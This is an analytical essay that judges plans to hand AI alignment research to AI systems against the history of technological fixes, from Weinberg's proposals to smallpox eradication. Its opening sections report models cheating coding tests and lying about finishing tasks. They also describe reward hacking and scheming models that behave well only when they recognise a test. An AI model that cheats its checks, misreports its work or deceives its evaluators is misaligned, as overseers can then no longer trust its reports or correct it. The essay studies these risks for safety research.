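# Relying on advanced AI to solve AI alignment, judged against the history of technological fixes

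## The plan to hand alignment research to AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, including when nobody is watching. Researchers have partial methods for aligning current systems but no proven method for systems far more capable than people. Several leading developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plan to use AI to close that gap. Their current systems would do a growing share of the research needed to keep the next systems aligned, until AI does most of it.

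Plans like this have a history outside computing. A technological fix is a technology that removes or reduces a problem without first changing people's behaviour or institutions. Some past fixes removed the problem. Others moved the harm to another place or time, and a few were promised but went undelivered for decades while the activity that depended on them went ahead. Judging which of these the AI plan resembles requires knowing how the handover would work and what would have to be true for it to succeed.

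### Why alignment gets harder as systems improve

Developers train an AI system rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They train a neural network on many examples, then adjust it by rewarding the outputs that people or automatic tests judge to be good. The result can be no better than the judging, because a grader that cannot tell a correct program from one that merely passes the tests will reward both. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, and it is common. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, cites figures that developers published about their own models. On coding tasks with no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

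A competent programmer can still catch that sort of cheating by reading the code. More capable systems have more ways to go wrong, and they produce longer arguments and more elaborate experiments, which take more skill to judge. Researchers worry most about scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that cuts corners on a coding test is not scheming in this sense. A scheming model might behave impeccably in every test because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case the testers would learn very little from its good behaviour.

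No one can measure alignment directly, because a developer would have to put a powerful system where it could cause serious harm and watch what it did. Researchers study stand-ins instead: tests of honesty, probes that read a model's internal activity, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Someone then has to judge how much the results imply about the real system in real use. Progress is easier to measure in research on capabilities, meaning what a system can do, since a team can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines success in alignment as models that do not autonomously cause harm and that "consistently behave in line with our Constitution", the document in which the company describes how its Claude models should act. Consistency is hard to establish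 because it includes behavior in situations that no test has covered.

### The handover, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues turn the various plans into a simple model. They number AI systems in order of capability, starting from Agent 0. Suppose a developer has Agent N at work and wants to deploy the more capable Agent N+1. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align the newcomer. They write code, run experiments, design tests and attack the new model to find its faults. All the evidence then goes into an overall safety assessment, which takes the form of a probability:

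P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 systems rated 99% should be free of scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. The paper adds in a footnote that, because Agent N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2.

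People delegate more in each round. Early on, agents optimise against measures that humans have chosen, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs, while humans set the direction and assemble the safety assessment. Even then, agents make more decisions than this division of labour suggests. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults must choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to build, how to read the transcript and what to report. Later, agents propose the measures and research directions themselves and draft the assessments, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. By then, human researchers resemble a funding body reading its grant holders' reports. The developer hands over primary responsibility once agents outperform humans at every relevant task.

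Since each round depends on the one before, the risks accumulate. If ten successive assessments each correctly estimate a 98% chance that the successor is sound, the chance that all ten successors are sound is about 82% (0.98^10). That chance is higher only if later rounds catch errors that earlier ones missed, or if the assessments improve along with the agents.

The chain also requires that Agent 0 not be scheming, and people have to establish that with existing methods because no trusted agent came before it. Each later agent must then be only slightly more capable than the one before. If Agent N+1 is far more capable than Agent N, the research needed to align it may be beyond Agent N and its human colleagues. In that case the developer at least knows that it has failed. A persuasive but wrong assessment is worse, because the developer then deploys a misaligned system in good faith. Bowkis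 and colleagues argue that this could happen even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

The model also requires the developer to deploy Agent N+1 only if the assessment is good enough, so somebody has to be willing to hold back a finished, valuable product if the assessment falls short, possibly while a competitor continues.

### From a "minimal viable product" to the current plans

The idea can be traced fairly precisely to 2022, when Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In the software business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike reasoned that humans can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems, and that fully solving alignment might be beyond them. A more modest goal was to build an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning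 stronger systems. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet, and it could be imperfectly aligned as long as it was sometimes very helpful.

The argument relied on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it. A researcher who could not think of a good approach might still pick the best out of a hundred that a machine had suggested. Leike added that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, human proposals will face the same problem. He also conceded that a system that can do alignment research is close to one that can speed up AI research in general, though he expected the automation of AI research to come anyway.

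OpenAI adopted the goal in 2023. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever was to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike later moved to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. Google DeepMind's plan has a comparable stage called "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, have each published a plan that includes a similar step.

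These plans differ in how much people give up to AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the distinction most carefully, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He keeps Leike's term for AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Humans may still supervise this labour, and its safety may still depend on them. He reserves "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Between the two, AI could do research on its own while people read the results and step in when they find a problem. Amplified oversight is among the more cautious plans, since AI systems assist the judge but a person still gives the verdict. The model in Bowkis and colleagues extends to a point where humans have passed on the main responsibility.

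Anthropic has handed part of its AI development to Claude, and that part is growing. *When AI builds itself*, the company's June 2026 account of its own operations, put Claude's share of newly merged code at more than 80%, while people still chose which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon a line of work. In September, *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026, in *The Washington Post*) reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from zero in February, with humans supervising and giving high-level direction. These figures cover AI development as a whole, and alignment research is only one part of it, but the habits of delegation are the same.

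The plans also differ on what a developer must show before delegating. Leike's proposal required little beyond people's ability to recognise good work. Bowkis and colleagues require a calibrated assessment that shows low risk, repeated for every generation. Carlsmith requires a way to evaluate the research, a way to prevent scheming or get good work from models despite it, and enough time, data, computing power and staff. He would first automate research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the resulting labour to work out how to automate the rest. Anthropic's experiments so far roughly follow that order. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. They called this task comparatively safe to automate because success is measured on a public benchmark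 rather than by fallible human judges.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith describes researchers who reject the whole approach because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. As he understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also thinks this progress will require humans with enhanced abilities, and probably a long global pause in the meantime.

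### Why developers want to delegate

The most obvious reason to hand alignment research to AI is that there are few alignment researchers and their work is slow. Leike complained in 2022 that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Four years later, Chen and colleagues still describe human time as the bottleneck, because someone has to propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix holds in new situations and has not damaged the model's other abilities.

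AI labour is fast, and a developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. One of Anthropic's regular tests asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. That test has a fixed goal and a clear score, which much of alignment research lacks. Anthropic also reports a test that comes closer to measuring judgement. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent an investigation in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the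 time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, which favours the models, so the increase is more informative than either percentage.

Carlsmith also argues that building a safe AI researcher as capable as the best human researchers should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. If humans could build a safe superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher and then have its help with the rest. They might also be able to build the researcher even if they could never build a safe superintelligence alone. Building the researcher first therefore rules out nothing that humans could have achieved alone, provided that this step takes little extra time and effort and the researcher is safe to use. Critics of the plan dispute both conditions.

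Speed makes the matter urgent. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps build still more capable AI. In the other, safe AI labour helps people make the next systems safe. If the first loop runs on machine labour while the second depends on scarce human labour, he expects capabilities to grow faster than people's ability to control them, unless developers hold back considerably.

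There is now evidence that the first loop has started. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or by 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident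 that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on their own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. That omission matters because METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop the pace from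 rising further. The published benchmark trend supports a real acceleration of uncertain size, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment about its cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that applies when progress, observed or expected, runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In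 an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods that use it, so their growth rates add. If compute grows at its old rate and the total grows twice as fast, efficiency must be growing more than twice as fast, and Cotra takes a range of two to three times. Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so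 labour must have grown four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which pushes the estimate to roughly ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Each step rests on a rough assumption, but a team of human alignment researchers that hired at its usual rate would fall behind under any of these numbers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives this reason for automating alignment research, describing it as increasingly important "to let safety research keep pace".

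Safety research may not get its share of the new labour. AI companies already employ many capable human researchers and assign most of them to capabilities, and they may well divide their AI researchers the same way. Defenders of the plan can reply that a constant share might be enough, since the labour in that share grows more powerful as the problem grows harder. Public evidence could help settle this, and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

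### Bootstrapping or deferral

One way to read the plan is as bootstrapping, which means using each generation of a tool to make or check a better one, so that errors shrink or someone catches them at each step. On this reading, Agent 0 can be imperfect, as long as it is good enough to leave its successor better understood than it was itself. The handover also lets a small number of people focus on the judgements that machines cannot yet make.

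Deferral means going ahead with a risky activity because you expect a later technology to deal with the risk. On this reading, developers build more capable systems today and leave aligning them to AI researchers that do not exist yet, and for now the plan mainly makes going ahead look reasonable. Carlsmith supports automating alignment research but grants that strategies of racing toward danger while promising to stop at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism". Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that in September, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

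An outsider would struggle to tell bootstrapping from deferral as long as every assessment is favourable. The difference appears when Agent N+1 is unsafe. In a working bootstrap, a test that does not share Agent N's blind spots reveals the fault, and the developer delays deployment. Under deferral, the fault goes unnoticed, or the developer deploys Agent N+1 anyway and gives it the problem to solve.

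## What a technological fix is and how to judge one

People argued about whether to trust technology with problems they had failed to solve by other means long before anyone proposed an automated alignment researcher. Much of that argument goes back to Alvin Weinberg, a reactor physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and coined the term "technological fix" in 1965.

### Weinberg's case

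Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are harder to solve than technological ones, partly because more people have to cooperate. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in a way that harms society. Solving it by "social engineering", his name for laws, education and moral persuasion, means getting each of them to change, for example by having fewer children or driving more carefully. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. Engineers can also tell more easily whether they have succeeded, whereas nobody knows exactly when a city has been renewed. Weinberg therefore asked how many social problems could be turned into technological ones. He counted a technology as a fix even if it only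 made the problem easier to solve.

He argued that mass production had made poverty tractable without the revolution Marx expected, because there was now enough to go round even if it was shared unfairly. He thought the hydrogen bomb discouraged large wars because people wanted to survive, without requiring them to become better people. The intrauterine device required one decision about birth control, whereas the pill required one every day. Safer cars, an idea he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, would protect people who insisted on driving drunk. Nuclear reactors would desalinate seawater so cheaply that Californians could keep their green lawns without taking water from anyone else.

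He also mentioned air conditioners, an idea he was calling fanciful by 1966 but had taken seriously a year earlier. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found the letters Weinberg sent to officials in August 1965, days after the riots in the Watts neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Weinberg had noticed that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, and he proposed cooling some 150,000 slum dwellings for about $40 million. He hoped this would make riots less likely until deeper social changes took effect.

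An older example makes the strongest case for the idea. In the 1920s Howard Scott, who led a movement for government by engineers, liked to tell how passengers used to fall from the crowded running boards of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education had not stopped the falls. Johnston (2018) retells the story in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, where the engineers simply built cars without platforms.

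Weinberg conceded that technological fixes are "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them badly enough, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example was the peace imposed by the bomb, which was weak because an aggressor still had a short-term advantage and because the gap between rich and poor countries would have to close eventually. He suggested civil defence for the first weakness, and nuclear energy and desalination for the second, which were also technological fixes. He ended by agreeing with his critics that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could offer more options and more time.

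Weinberg also made promises about desalination. He had little doubt that huge nuclear plants would be built on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and he expected the water to become cheap enough for farming. He and Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, worked with Israeli and Egyptian engineers on such a scheme, but the US government did not pursue it. Richard Meier, a planner whose earlier work resembled Weinberg's, objected that such large complexes had been "dismal failures" because their designers neglected settlement, law, education and marketing. Weinberg later recalled that he had seen nuclear energy as a "magical panacea".

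Johnston also noticed that Weinberg's definition of a fix kept shifting between a temporary repair that gave social methods time to work and a large system that would make those methods unnecessary. A temporary repair is worth having only if somebody does the slower social work in the meantime, while a replacement has to be good enough to work without it. Plans to automate alignment research have the same ambiguity. Leike's "minimal viable product" was meant to help people with a problem they would keep working on, but by the last stage of the handover the machines have taken over most of the work.

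### Four shortcuts and the objection about symptoms

The most common complaint against technological fixes is that they treat symptoms rather than causes. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni accepted that description but defended the practice. According to the bibliography in Newberry's *Technological Fix*, he argued in 1968 for using technology to treat the symptoms of pressing social problems. Five years later, he and a colleague at Columbia University looked at the evidence.

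Etzioni and Remp (1973), in *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, reviewed existing evaluations of four measures: methadone, an opioid that clinics give to people addicted to heroin; Antabuse, a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol; the breath analyser, used for road safety; and gun control, used to reduce crime. They required a shortcut to work without very large new resources, psychotherapy, total planning or a revolution. They answered the complaint that such measures treat only symptoms by reviewing the main alternatives. This is a fair response, because a cure for the root cause is no use if nobody can carry it out. Overall, they cautiously concluded that handling such problems technologically may be the answer. They also analysed the limits of the evaluations they relied on.

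Dorothy Nelkin reached a gloomier view in a book on methadone alone, published the same year. As Points' *Intolerable Normalcies* recounts, she expected methadone to have a tenuous future as a chemical "fix" for addiction. Both views were partly right, because the treatment worked but did not remove the social conflict around it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drugs and Drug Policy* credits methadone with "amply demonstrated success" and adds that it remains politically controversial.

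### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

Neither Weinberg nor his early critics had a method for telling in advance which problems suit a fix. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University offered one in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, a commentary on their article, lists the rules:

1. The technology must "largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
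2. People must be able to assess its effects by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research and development is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it concentrates on improving "a standardized technical core that already exists".

Sarewitz and Nelson drew the rules from a comparison between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Society values both, and researchers have studied both at length, but only vaccination has a dependable technology.

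A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing a disease, so it works reliably even in an American health system described as "notoriously dysfunctional" in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Teaching children to read has no comparable fix, and the best approach depends heavily on the setting. Research findings have to pass through teacher training, incentives, school organisation and public policy before they help a child, and much can go wrong along the way.

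The second rule explains how vaccination spread among people who agreed on little else. Its benefit is plain, so doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate without sharing a theory. Some people have opposed vaccines from the start, on moral and practical grounds, but the results are hard to dispute, and vaccines have steadily improved in ways that address many objections about efficacy and risk. In the teaching of reading, by contrast, no method has gained lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that results have improved, even over a century.

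As for the third rule, the first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, with little help from basic research, but it gave later researchers a definite object to improve. Nelson's lecture slides, *The uneven evolution of human know how*, list vaccines among effective technologies with a "shallow scientific base". They describe education as a technology with a "weak core", where tight routines often make performance worse. A fix can evidently work before anyone understands why, as long as people can see whether it works. That is mildly encouraging for AI alignment, which also lacks a settled theory.

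The second rule is less encouraging because nobody can measure alignment directly. In much of the research, as in reading research, experts disagree about what counts as improvement. In Anthropic's first automation experiments, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults that a public benchmark can score. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that when a problem fails the rules, funders should neither expect nor advertise success in the short or medium term, and should describe the work as basic exploration with a significant chance of failure.

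The rules can guide bets on a technology, but they guarantee nothing. In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) argue that meeting them is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory behind him and no standard core to improve. To make the rules usable, the paper has experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, then combines the scores p₁, p₂ and p₃ into one measure of promise, F(p₁, p₂, p₃). F must never fall when a score rises, and it must treat the rules as equally important. It must also satisfy a "veto axiom", which makes F equal 0 if any score is 0.

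Multiplying the scores, unlike averaging them, meets these conditions. Suppose a technology scores 0.9 on cause, 0.9 on its technical core and 0.1 on whether anyone can judge its effects. The average is still 0.63, but the product is only 0.08. Volta broke two of the rules and succeeded anyway, but his success was partly due to chance. It is compatible with giving a low score a veto if the veto is about what a sensible funder should count on beforehand.

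The rules also leave out cost, scale and timing. When Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change, they recommended concentrating research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over low-carbon energy. A technology may be improvable in their sense and still arrive too late for the people relying on it.

### The critics and what they leave standing

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess objected mainly to how the designers of technological fixes define the problem. As Johnston summarises him, enthusiasts for fixes favour existing ways of life and economic interests, because they take these as given and look only for solutions that seem "reasonable" within them. Designers therefore underestimate both the size of the problem and the side effects of the solution. Naess called short-term environmental repairs of this kind "shallow ecology" and contrasted them with a "deep ecology"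 that would consider social, cultural and technical changes together. The philosopher Alan Drengson added that a short-term fix can hide the source of a larger problem.

Johnston himself worries about power. People who accept a fix may not see how a company or government framed the problem for them, and those who bear the side effects often have no say. He asks engineers to consider marginal groups, future generations, other species and distant environments as well as their clients. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* addresses similar concerns by setting two conditions for a good design: serious study of the wider consequences, and a voice for the people affected.

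In the mid-1970s the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine as sensible fixes but criticized Weinberg for overlooking the social structure of poverty. He answered that social fixes also have unforeseen side effects, and that they go wrong more often because they try to address the underlying problem. *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) gives a milder example of a social fix with a drawback. The national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which the United States adopted to save fuel, had probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, but it made every driver's trips longer. More efficient cars would have saved the fuel without slowing drivers down. Weinberg also acknowledged that technological fixes do harm. He blamed the interstate highways for much of the decay of American cities and described a "band-aid society" that applies fixes on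 top of fixes.

His few examples cannot show that technology usually does better, but they do undercut the idea that a fix is suspect merely because it is technological. Fixes are neither good nor bad in themselves, and the same device can work well or badly depending on how people use it. An article in Washington Monthly compares two ways US courts use breath tests on convicted drunk drivers. An ignition interlock stops the offender's car from starting after a failed test, while a programme called 24/7 Sobriety requires the offender to take the test in front of staff twice a day. According to the article, the evidence for 24/7 Sobriety is good and the evidence for the interlock is much weaker, perhaps because an offender can drive somebody else's car.

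### Five questions for the cases

Five questions follow from this debate, and they apply to a vaccine as much as to the handover of alignment research:

1. Does the fix act on the cause?
2. Is there an independent check?
3. Does the target adapt?
4. Where does the remaining risk go?
5. Would people notice a failure in time to recover?

The question about causes comes from Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule. The cause a fix acts on need not be the deepest one, as long as acting on it stops the harm. A vaccine prevents disease without reducing poverty or overcrowding. Cooling the homes in Watts would have reduced the heat that accompanied riots, but not the racism, poverty and harsh policing that had angered the rioters.

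The question about checking goes further than their second rule, because a clear and uncontroversial criterion can still mislead, as reward hacking shows. An independent check is a test of success that does not share the faults of the thing it tests. Weinberg came close to this idea in 1967, when he worried that much American nuclear strategy came from experts at the RAND Corporation who seemed to operate on their own. He proposed two competing institutes, modeled on the paired national laboratories that "keep each other honest". Such rivalry fails when both sides make correlated errors, which are mistakes they share because of a common cause, such as the same training or data.

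None of the three rules mentions adaptation, so the third question is an addition, though the literature already had examples, such as the driver who borrows a car. Drug policy has a subtler one. Issues in Science and Technology points out that making each use of a drug safer may lead people to use more of it. If a policy cut the harm per use by 30% and use then rose by 50%, total harm would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Bacteria adapt without any intention, and reward hacking is the equivalent in AI training.

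The fourth question, raised by both the critics and Weinberg himself, is about displaced risk, which is harm that a fix moves to another place, time, group or kind of damage instead of removing it. Weinberg's example was the aqueduct, which relieved a shortage in Southern California by taking water from Northern California. The risk that remains can also grow with use. Weinberg thought about one meltdown in 200 years was acceptable for 100 reactors, but he calculated that the same rate per reactor would mean one every two years with 10,000.

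The last question is also an addition, and it matters most for deferral. After a streetcar accident, the builder could see the injury and change the next car. If nuclear deterrence failed, everyone would know at once and nobody could undo it. A flawed safety assessment of an AI system might go unnoticed for several generations. Weinberg's strongest claim for fixes was that they give people time, but people can use that time only if they learn early enough that the fix is failing.

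Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule has no question of its own because it is used to predict how fast research will improve a fix, rather than to judge whether the fix is sound. The rule is still relevant to bootstrapping, which needs something definite for each generation to improve.

The eight cases ahead, six from history and two from AI, were chosen for variety and are not a representative sample. Historians remember the smallpox vaccine because it succeeded spectacularly, while many modest fixes and abandoned proposals have left little trace. The share of these cases that worked is therefore not an estimate of the AI plan's chance of success. The cases can offer evidence about which conditions were present when a fix held and which were missing when it did not. That evidence needs care, because anyone who knows how a case ended can find a condition that seems to explain it. Asking the same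 questions of every case reduces this risk but does not remove it. Neither Etzioni and Remp nor Nelkin had the benefit of hindsight about methadone in 1973.

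## Smallpox vaccine and antibiotics: a fix that lasted and one that wears out

The smallpox vaccine and antibiotics are both among the great successes of medicine. Most people no longer need the vaccine because the disease is gone, while doctors keep needing new antibiotics because bacteria evolve resistance to the old ones. Much of the difference comes from whether the target could adapt to the fix.

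### How the smallpox campaign worked

Sarewitz and Nelson used vaccination as their model of a dependable fix, yet the smallpox vaccine existed for more than 170 years before smallpox disappeared. The English physician Edward Jenner proposed in 1796 that infecting people with cowpox, a mild relative of smallpox, would protect them. Smallpox still killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. By the 1950s vaccination had eliminated it from industrialised countries. In hot countries the vaccine often failed, and governments lost interest whenever cases fell.

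The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified smallpox eradication programme in January 1967. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, estimates that smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. The disease was constantly present in 31 countries and territories. Many governments doubted that the programme could succeed. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had already failed, and the programme's annual budget of $2.4 million passed with only two votes more than it needed from WHO's member states.

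Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who directed the eradication programme, gave much of the credit to a better vaccine. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes a freeze-dried version from the 1950s that survived for more than a month at 37°C. Only a few of the more than 40 laboratories making smallpox vaccine used it. The laboratories that checked their vaccine at all typically gave it to eight to ten rabbits or people and looked for a sore. The programme asked a Dutch and a Canadian laboratory to test the vaccines independently, and perhaps 80% or more of those intended for use in 1967 were seriously substandard. Consultants then wrote a production manual, UNICEF supplied freeze-drying machines, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the standard. Without the outside tests, the programme could have kept counting vaccinations that didn't protect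 anyone.

The bifurcated needle, which holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs, used a quarter of the usual amount per dose. A new vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes, then vaccinate 500 people a day with a success rate above 95%. Teams with jet injectors were faster, averaging 2,000 people a day in Guinea according to *Smallpox Eradication*, but only where they could gather a crowd. The needle worked just as well at a single home. Successful vaccination also left a distinctive sore, so even untrained staff could return and check whether it had worked.

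At first the programme aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every country. *Smallpox* explains that this was not effective in the worst-affected regions because health services were poor and often had no cold storage. India had at least 550 million people, so even 80% coverage would have left 110 million unprotected, and the virus could keep circulating wherever enough of them lived close together.

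William Foege, a missionary in eastern Nigeria who had trained at the US Centers for Disease Control, showed that teams could do better by targeting outbreaks. They looked for patients and isolated them, then traced, vaccinated and quarantined the people those patients had met. The virus then had nobody left to infect, even if most of the country remained unvaccinated. This worked because smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought and infected people without symptoms did not pass it on.

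The method depended on hearing about cases quickly. In India, reports passed through a hierarchy of offices and usually reached the vaccination teams too late. The programme therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in periodic ten-day sweeps. The first sweeps found tens or even hundreds of cases where officials had reported none. Little more than 18 months later, the searchers found India's last case. In Indonesia, a worker could map outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash, because children aged 8 to 12 knew which houses had cases.

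*Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, a tribute to the programme's director, calls Foege's strategy "vastly better" than indiscriminate mass vaccination. But Henderson thought the heat-stable vaccine and the better vaccination technique were even more critical, and pointed out that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they could set up the new system. A potent vaccine was evidently enough in some places, but the crowded and mobile populations of South Asia also required the searches.

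By 1973 only five countries still had endemic smallpox. War twice helped the virus return to places that had been free of it, as refugees carried it back into Bangladesh in 1972 and from Ethiopia into Somalia in 1976. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. In May 1980 WHO's member states formally accepted that smallpox was gone. Over 13 years the programme had cost about $98 million in international money, twice the forecast, and the affected countries had spent about $200 million. Smallpox had cost the world more than $1.35 billion in 1967 alone.

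### Why the fix lasted, and what remained

Smallpox had unusual weaknesses. It infected only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it, and nobody carried the virus for years without knowing. Survivors were immune for life, and a single dose of vaccine gave long protection. The rash made patients easy to recognise. Polio is much harder to track, because at most about one infected person in 1,000 develops paralysis and the virus can spread across large areas undetected.

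An effective drug is not enough to eliminate a disease when infections go undetected. A single dose of penicillin cures yaws, a bacterial disease, and mass treatment in the 1950s and 1960s reduced it dramatically. But persistent, hard-to-detect infections kept it spreading while governments lost interest, and it later returned in many African countries.

The smallpox virus also never evolved a way around the vaccine. The vaccine contains a live, related virus, and the immune system learns to recognise many of its parts, so a single mutation would not have been enough for smallpox to escape. Vaccination usually prevented infection altogether, so the virus had little chance to multiply and mutate in vaccinated people. Each contained outbreak then left fewer viruses in which a useful mutation could arise.

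Confirming that smallpox was gone took nearly as much care as eradicating it, because some governments had concealed cases and countries would stop vaccinating only if they trusted reports from everywhere else. From 1973, WHO sent independent commissions of scientists to formerly infected countries at least two years after the last known case, which gave any hidden chain of infection time to produce visible patients. The 22 commissions visited 63 countries and deliberately included sceptics. Indonesia's government set a precedent by letting the commission go anywhere, read any record and question anyone. The commissions could still have missed something, but the mistake would have become clear as soon as somebody developed the rash.

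Eradication also ended the harm from the vaccine itself. The United States had no smallpox in 1968, but about 14 million vaccinations that year put 238 people in hospital and killed nine. A country that only kept smallpox under control would have had to accept such losses indefinitely.

The remaining danger was in laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, became the last person known to have died of smallpox. She had worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, but investigators have never agreed on how it reached her. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived.

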